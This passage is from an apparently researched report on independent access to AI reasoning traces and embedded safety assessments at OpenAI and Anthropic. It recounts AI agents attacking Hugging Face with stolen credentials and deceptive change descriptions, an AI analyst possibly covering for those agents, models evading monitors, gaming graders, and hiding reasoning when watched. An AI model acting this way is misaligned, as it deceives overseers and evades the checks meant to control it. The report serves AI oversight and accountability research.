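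Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was investigating. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked by the team to review the case, said the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was above all "very credulous".

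A more worrying possibility is that Sol covered for the agents in the attack. About 5% of them ran on Sol, and those agents had knowingly cooperated in unauthorised activity. The researchers noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they were not confident that they would have spotted any. Having another company's model analyse the raw traces would have been an obvious check, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to process them.

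By the end, the team had almost all of the relevant transcripts, so error depended less on the size of the sample than on the chance that the reader would recognise a behaviour, which is d in the formula for detecting rare behaviour. METR had given a figure for this with its monitor of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the Hugging Face report gives none for Sol's searches.

The conclusion that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face is secure, because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on an absence of evidence and the reader was biased towards charitable interpretations. Sol found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. A clear attempt to raise the alarm would probably have been easier to notice than a subtle deception.

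Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They also say, surely correctly, that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. The team read some random passages but reports no overall error rate. Having people read a random sample of passages without Sol's commentary would have helped readers judge how far to trust the rest.

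### Thirty excerpts

The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the raw traces. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around anything they were unsure they had understood. They left out one excerpt because a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision.

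A paraphrase is adequate when an agent simply writes that it wants to help the others, but less so when the meaning is in doubt, because readers see only the interpretation and cannot propose a better one. In one case, the team warns that it may have misunderstood what an agent was planning to intercept. Readers also cannot judge from a paraphrase how legible the internal model's reasoning was, which would have been useful evidence in the dispute over Astra a few days later. OpenAI may have feared that competitors could learn from the style of the raw text, but the 30 published excerpts already give some idea of it. A limit on the number of excerpts also treats those that reveal something about training the same as those that do not.

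OpenAI could also redact any other non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Those redactions include how the company trained and used the internal model, how large the agents' budgets were and how often containers reset. The team also says it may have rounded some reset counts in a way it deliberately does not describe. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing but have to trust the team's judgement about what was important.

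The researchers could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices but did much of their writing elsewhere, which left small gaps that another look at the data might have filled. In one footnote, they admit that they lost track of which agent had written a quoted piece of reasoning. In another, they say that they do not know whether an agent carried out an experiment that would have sacrificed its own run to benefit the others.

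OpenAI commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the team made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. By contrast, METR had reported no changes of tone as a result of OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. The team explains in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected the team's judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell what the report would have emphasised if METR had been less accommodating.

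### A precedent on OpenAI's terms

Wijk and colleagues consider the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, let them question nine researchers in some depth and gave them more data on request. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The newsletter Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

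Critics objected to the terms, including Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the investigation. He told The Indian Express that it had covered only a small part of the events, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more relevant to judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued that intellectual property was no excuse, since outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect.

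Shlegeris's objection is hard to answer from the report, because more transcripts from the week of the attack could not show what happened in OpenAI's systems the week after. METR's praise is easier to accept for how OpenAI responded to requests than for the terms OpenAI first set. Under the original two-day arrangement, the team would have had about 285 transcripts, chosen by OpenAI, from agents that wrote perhaps 30% of the messages about the attack. The team got the rest because it measured the gap and OpenAI was willing to fill it, though the company could rightfully have refused.

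## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In an early embedded assessment in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in March that the researcher had found several new vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face team also worked on a company's premises, but to reconstruct one incident rather than to test safeguards then in use.

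### What remote testing leaves out

A tester with a private endpoint can read raw traces and repeat tasks at will, but only with model versions the company supplies and on tasks the tester has thought of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to ensure that such results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

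An assessor inside the company can use internal monitoring data to examine the agents' real work, including the runs that the company's monitors flagged while staff were using the model. If the assessor can also draw a random sample of the runs the monitors passed, they can estimate how much the monitors miss.

Training records show which attempts the company rewarded, what each grader could read and what the company changed after somebody found a fault. Redwood had no such records when it reviewed OpenAI's account of the accidental grading. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training. An assessor can give several of them the same tasks to find out when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but an assessor needs a series of checkpoints, and records of the training between them, to work out what training changed.

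Conversations with staff help because an outsider doesn't know which records exist or what is odd about them. For example, the Hugging Face team learned from an OpenAI researcher that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases.

With checkpoints and training records, an assessor could start to answer the question METR raised about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors, namely whether a model that shows fewer faults has improved or has become better at hiding them. Suppose that a share p₁ of traces from an early checkpoint contain talk of tricking the grader, and a smaller share p₂ from a later one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the assessor needs roughly

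n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

randomly drawn traces from each checkpoint. If the share fell from 2% to 1%, n is about 2,300. That would establish only that the talk became rarer. The assessor would then check the training records for anything that penalised it, and give both checkpoints a task that tempts them to cheat. If the talk halved and the cheating did not, the model probably learned to keep quiet. An assessor with only the finished model can do none of this.

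### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test its internal monitoring system. Their stay overlapped with the first two visits of the Hugging Face team. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that "never left the premises". They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

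OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than this summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had redacted.

There is good reason to keep much of such a report private, since a detailed account of how to get past a monitor is useful to an attacker and possibly to a future model trained on it. But this does not explain why the researchers could not disclose that something had been redacted. In the Hugging Face report, the team could at least mark the important gaps. The pilot, in the same summer, gave METR deeper access to OpenAI's systems but less freedom to describe the results, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI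 removed only technical details or also a conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

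In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. This would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Such access goes well beyond testing a model, because an evaluator could find that a model was safe enough but that the company had broken its own rules in releasing it.

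Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The agreement is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic promised to name more evaluators in the following weeks, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

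AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the letter says, the evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Direct funding breaks the third condition only if the amount depends on the findings. The second could be harder for Accenture to meet because it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Accenture would fail that condition if this work includes significant business with Anthropic.

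Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. It has also published its assessment of how far AI is accelerating research at the company. The misalignment review, at least, was only a review of a document, which is a much narrower task than the one Anthropic described in September.

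OpenAI published its conditions for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish. A week later, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

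### Secrets and the right to publish

As late as 5 October, while making these promises in public, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

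Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

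Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control", at least until a new evaluator has earned the company's trust. OpenAI's description of its standard practice does not match the summer pilot, in which outside assessors could not independently disclose redactions.

The companies say they worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. A person who has spent months with the training code knows far more about how to build a similar model than an auditor who has only read traces. The field is small, and people move between laboratories and evaluators. One of Reuters' sources said the companies were discussing having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working inside another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols now include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

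Theft is another risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping all the work on company devices, as OpenAI did in the pilot, largely addresses this risk without limiting what the researchers may conclude.

The other precautions can weaken the assessment. Staff may speak less freely if a colleague is listening, and the ban on simultaneous work would make it harder for one team to compare companies. Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, knowing the number of loops in Astra's layers would help a competitor, but it would also help determine how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

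A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which is ordinary in business. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, argues that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR had admitted in the Hugging Face report that concern about discouraging future invitations affected how the team wrote and edited it.

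### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on the 2025 position paper on monitoring reasoning traces. In September, Korbak had relayed OpenAI's explanation of why Astra was harder to monitor. He had also been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

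The researchers and the company disagree about the reason.

In a post on 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

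Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers added that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said that they were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances, and that the dismissals were a warning to other staff against working closely with outsiders.

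OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust but did not say what they had done. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers and preserve the ability to monitor its models.

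Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. An employer may have proper reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, and three people who have just lost their jobs have an obvious interest in how others see it. But the effect on embedded assessment doesn't depend entirely on who is right, because an employee who doesn't know why the three lost their jobs can't be sure which conversations with an assessor are safe. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If his secondhand account is accurate, assessors would not learn much from talking to employees unless OpenAI did more than permit the conversations.

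### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. METR and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems and how to evaluate them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model.

The table lists the terms OpenAI and the assessors announced, as quoted or described by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

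| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Access to traces and training runs | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence |
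| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | None reported | Training runs and model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | None reported | Samples of checkpoints, of attempts in training and evaluation, and of monitoring records from that run | No specific terms reported |
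| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, and supporting data on behaviour | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, but does not explicitly mention raw reasoning traces. METR should still see them, since its access covers "rollouts", the records of a model's attempts, which normally include the reasoning. Apollo has to judge whether the reasoning behind misconduct would be detectable, which would be very hard to do from summaries. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report explicitly agreed to provide raw chains of thought. The same wording in OpenAI's list would have avoided the kind of doubt that the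 word "outputs" leaves in the EU's Code of Practice.

METR's assessment comes closest to covering what the Hugging Face team had to leave out, namely how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR can now sample attempts and checkpoints from one very large training run, choose its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. However, it cannot tell from one run how representative that run is of the company's other models. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than in METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR was also interested in studying internal incidents, and in a lawsuit filed the same week, California's attorney general alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, had only preliminary agreement.

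Transluce's restriction on publication may prove important. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious fault in such a model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to defeat the rules and safeguards that control it:

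1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's outside tests of o1 and GPT-5 could address the second claim and, once Apollo had traces, part of the fourth. The first and third claims require internal records. The third also depends on the fourth, because a record with no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected one. Apollo's first report will cover training, and its second will sensibly cover internal use and detectability together with the evaluations.

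Apollo's six people could put in 24 person-months of work over four months if all of them work full time. The summer pilot had two people for three weeks. But OpenAI and Apollo have agreed in advance on the models, periods and questions that the access covers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). These limits could matter a great deal for the third claim. For example, if models attempted subversion in May and the agreed period began in June, Apollo could truthfully report that it had found no attempts. The report would have to state the period prominently, and Apollo has promised to set out its limitations and the questions it could not assess.

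OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Apollo says the company agreed not to withhold or redact anything simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, but OpenAI may still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, leaving readers with no way to check Apollo's judgement.

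A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a statement confirming it) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a grader had access to reasoning traces for part of a training run. Apollo could check the grader's settings in the training records and publish the finding if the records confirmed it. If the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the grader's access. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had been unable to confirm something relevant to the claim about training, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

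The rule has some merit, because people misremember and a company can fairly object to a report that presents rumor as fact. A journalist would want a second source too. But here the second source is often the company under assessment. If OpenAI declined to attest to what the engineer said, readers couldn't tell whether the engineer was wrong or the details were secret or embarrassing. Asking for attestation may also reveal who talked, especially if only a few people knew.

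OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore know if an employee wanted to raise a concern about a manager. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

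### Whether this is employee-like access

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the investigations were worth doing. But he argued that they did not meet Altman's pledge. The assessments are short pilots, and the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and may talk only to certain staff. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

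Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the terms of the METR collaboration "extremely narrow". He said the four collaborations were reasonable in themselves and would be good news if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

The three dismissed researchers also saw the announcement as a retreat, and said the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. The three know more than other critics about how OpenAI deals with assessors, but they are in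 a dispute with the company.

OpenAI described the agreements differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were the most important for assessing key safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to "deepen these relationships over time". The company calls the agreements a pilot and a first phase.

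Ahmad's defence is reasonable on the technical material. Probably few employees can sample checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from the company's largest run, and an assessor with a narrow question may not need much else. The defence does not answer the objection about people and messages, because ordinary employees don't need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to about work. The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but it doesn't justify giving less than Altman promised.

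The gap is largest in the part of Anthropic's definition that concerns decisions. To verify safety commitments, an evaluator has to see who decided to continue a training run or release a model, what they knew and whether anyone objected. Much of that would be in messages and meetings. The closest thing in OpenAI's agreements is the second stage of Transluce's work. In early 2027, Transluce is to receive information on how evaluation results inform decisions to release models, though OpenAI and Transluce have so far only said that they intend to do this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) severely criticizes the terms but does not discuss this second stage.

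## Proposals for fuller access by independent researchers

OpenAI chose all four of the assessors it announced in November 2026. Several proposals would open raw traces to researchers whom the developer has not chosen. The argument behind them runs roughly like this:

1. Raw traces contain evidence about safety that outsiders cannot get anywhere else.
2. Developers have an interest in what people report about their models.
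3. A few invited assessors cannot cover the field.
4. Findings that nobody can repeat deserve less trust.
5. Therefore more independent researchers should have access to raw traces.

Even if the first four claims are all true, wider access could still do more harm than good, so the argument also has to show that some form of access has tolerable risks.

### How far the argument holds

A harmful action does not by itself show that a model meant harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, proposes that investigators read the trace to form hypotheses about what drove the model, then test them by changing the model's environment. Because nobody knows the true cause for certain, the paper relies on independent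 experiments that support the same explanation.

A researcher without the trace could still test hypotheses, but would have to guess which ones were worth testing. The claim that the evidence exists nowhere else is therefore a little too strong. The evidence may also be short-lived. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, quotes the joint position paper's warning that there is "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist". That is a reason to open access soon and to avoid spending years building an expensive system for it.

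*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss too much if they can only send inputs and read outputs. It calls for access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, and to information about its development, such as training data and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, and emphasises that it carries fewer risks, works for any kind of model, and gives results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice.

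That guarantee now looks doubtful. A study listed in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 covered 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap, and the guarantee fails if they then behave better.

A reasoning trace is text that the model produced, so it is literally an output. An ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore gets less than full black-box access, and even someone who thinks researchers should have only black-box access could ask for the trace.

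Developers obviously have an interest in the results, but it doesn't follow that they distort them. OpenAI published Astra's poor monitorability scores and let METR report Sol's cheating. The difficulty is how to interpret the absence of bad news. Suppose that a share q of models have a serious fault, that an assessor finds the fault with probability d, and that the developer blocks a finding with probability w. If no report of a fault appears, and assessors never raise false alarms, the chance that the model has one is

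q(1 − d(1 − w)) / (q(1 − d(1 − w)) + 1 − q)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular problem, and that independent researchers would detect the problem 80% of the time if it existed. If they report no problem and the developer never blocks a finding, the chance that the model has the problem falls to about 5%. If the developer would block half of the findings that reveal a problem, the chance is 13%. If it would block them all, the chance is still 20%, as if nobody had assessed the model. Readers don't know what share the developer would block, so a veto makes a report of no problem less informative even if the developer never uses the veto.

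Invited assessors have their own interests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. That appears to break the condition about other significant business in the evaluators' open letter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Academics have interests too, because an alarming result about a famous model attracts more attention than a dull one. But their interests differ from the developer's, and they can check one another's work.

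METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models since 2023. METR produced all 12 reports on closed models in partnership with the developers. The three without company involvement cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and none of the 15 covers a model from Google or xAI. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote of its early partnerships that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had too little access and no right to disclose its findings.

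In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees much deeper, employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, responded, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports. Six people with this access may still learn more than hundreds with an API. The better argument for wider access is that different people ask different questions. METR, Apollo and Redwood concentrate on loss of control, while Green and colleagues had to use open models to study personal data in traces.

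Repeating studies has already proved useful. Guan and colleagues corrected OpenAI's monitorability scores, and METR researchers replicated a Google DeepMind study of monitoring and found evidence that monitoring works on other companies' models. A finding can also be trustworthy when the events behind it can't be repeated. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face attack, but a second team could reanalyse the same transcripts using a different model to do most of the reading. That would require someone to keep the transcripts and share them with the second team.

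### An API or a secure room

The proposals differ in which risks they reduce.

| Design | Copying by rivals | Users' private data | Dangerous content | Pressure to make traces look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API for vetted researchers | Low if the developer caps the volume | Low, since researchers write the prompts | Reduced by vetting | Low, unless published excerpts cause embarrassment |
| Secure reading room | Lowest, though people can remember what they read | Manageable on site | Manageable on site | Low |
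| Random samples drawn by a third party | Low | High if the sample includes customers' conversations | Reduced by screening | Moderate, since any run may enter the sample |
| Published fixed set | Limited in size but permanent | Low if all the prompts are artificial | Needs removal before publication | High |
| Legal protection for researchers | Copiers may pose as researchers | Depends on the disclosure rules | Depends on the disclosure rules | Little direct effect |
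| Mandatory investigation after incidents | Low under confidentiality terms | High if the incident involved users | Manageable | Moderate, since traces become evidence against the developer |

Davies and Bearman recommended an API for accredited researchers and governments. The AI Disclosures Project, a programme at the Social Science Research Council, had made a broader proposal in June 2025 in its newsletter, Asimov's Addendum. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to validate methods of interpreting models, and regulators would get auditable decision processes. The proposal did not specify who would vet the researchers. The industry has since moved towards providing summaries instead of full traces.

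Under such a scheme, a researcher would describe the planned study to a reviewing body, sign confidentiality terms and receive a key to an endpoint that returns raw traces. OpenAI already does the technical part for METR, but running an endpoint for outsiders takes work. Anthropic said that collaborating with METR had required "significant science and engineering support". In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who apparently took part said that Anthropic was overhauling its systems at the time, that it was difficult to keep the model available with proper access controls, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact.

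The comment also suggests requiring that at least one person at METR have access to any model that at least ten people at a laboratory can use. This would cover internal models, which a programme for academics might well leave out.

A cap on the volume of traces would address most of the concern about copying, but not the concern that developers will train their models to produce more presentable traces. After METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which the trace followed instructions, their average controllability on a different set of tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Training a model to avoid a few embarrassing phrases might therefore make it better at shaping its traces in general. Access agreements should prohibit such training, although researchers with only API access could not check whether the developer had complied.

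A secure room lets researchers see more sensitive material. Casper and colleagues discuss physical safeguards of this kind alongside technical and legal ones, and the Hugging Face team worked under a version of them. Anthropic has gone further with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

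Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, is in this tier.
- The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- The highest tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

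METR's terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, under which assessors could not independently disclose redactions. But customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. If a dispute like the one over Astra arose about a Claude model, METR could read the traces but still be unable to tell whether looped layers had made them less informative.

METR has asked for more. The day before Anthropic's announcement, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Also in October, it proposed alignment assessments to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. For independent experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones reports, METR wants the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training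 code and simulation tools. OpenAI's November agreement covers only part of what METR has proposed, for one training run.

The main drawback of a secure room for reading traces is that few people can use it. Researchers have to travel, the company has to supervise them, and somebody has to decide what they may take out. Some statistical offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and firms in a secure setting, and staff check the results for confidential data before releasing them. A room for traces could work the same way if the checker were independent of the developer and could remove secrets but not conclusions. After its work with four companies on the Frontier Risk Report, METR called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should learn.

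### Samples and published sets

The EU Code already requires random samples but does not say who draws them. A third party could do it in three steps:

1. The developer supplies a numbered list of all runs in an agreed period, without their content.
2. The third party picks numbers at random and receives those transcripts.
3. It removes private data and passes the transcripts to researchers, with a note of what it removed.

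The weak point is the list. If the developer leaves out some runs, a perfectly random draw from the rest will still mislead. For commercial use, the third party could send some runs of its own through ordinary customer accounts and check that they appear. If the developer omitted a share m of runs at random, the chance that all k of these test runs would be on the list is

(1 − m)ᵏ

If 5% of runs were missing from the list, a third party with 60 test runs would have just under a 5% chance of failing to notice. But a developer that omitted only the runs its monitor had flagged would leave harmless test runs on the list, so some of the test runs would have to provoke behaviour that the monitor would flag. For runs inside the company, the third party would need another independent record, such as the message board that the Hugging Face team had.

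Private data is the hardest problem when the sample covers ordinary customers. A comment on *Can we collect real-world examples of misalignment while preserving privacy?* suggests several options, including working with open-source projects, sharing only with a few research centres, and asking the affected organisation for permission. The commenter thinks asking permission might be useful even if only 1% agreed. Those transcripts would help show what kinds of misconduct occur, but they would be a selected sample, because organisations that agree may differ from those that refuse. The commenter also considers anonymised transcripts much less useful unless they retain enough detail to reproduce the behaviour. Samples from a company's evaluations avoid most of the privacy problem, but they don't show how people use the model in practice.

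Anyone can analyse a published dataset, including researchers who would never pass a vetting process. A possible template is METR's MALT dataset, which collects natural and prompted examples of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, such as sandbagging and exploiting scoring rules. A developer could publish a similar dataset for each new model, with raw traces and artificial prompts. The same forum comment suggests a norm of releasing the relevant transcripts from real incidents once the company has fixed the fault, much as security researchers disclose vulnerabilities.

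A fixed set of published transcripts takes little further work after the initial screening, and every reader works from the same evidence. But researchers can't use it to answer questions that require a new run, and the company can't take it back if it turns out to contain something dangerous. Publication also revives the pressure to shape traces for readers, which OpenAI avoided by hiding them. Letting a third party choose the transcripts after training has finished would protect the model under study from that pressure, but not its successor. Later models may also learn from published transcripts what an alignment test looks like, which could make them harder to test.

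### Protection and investigation

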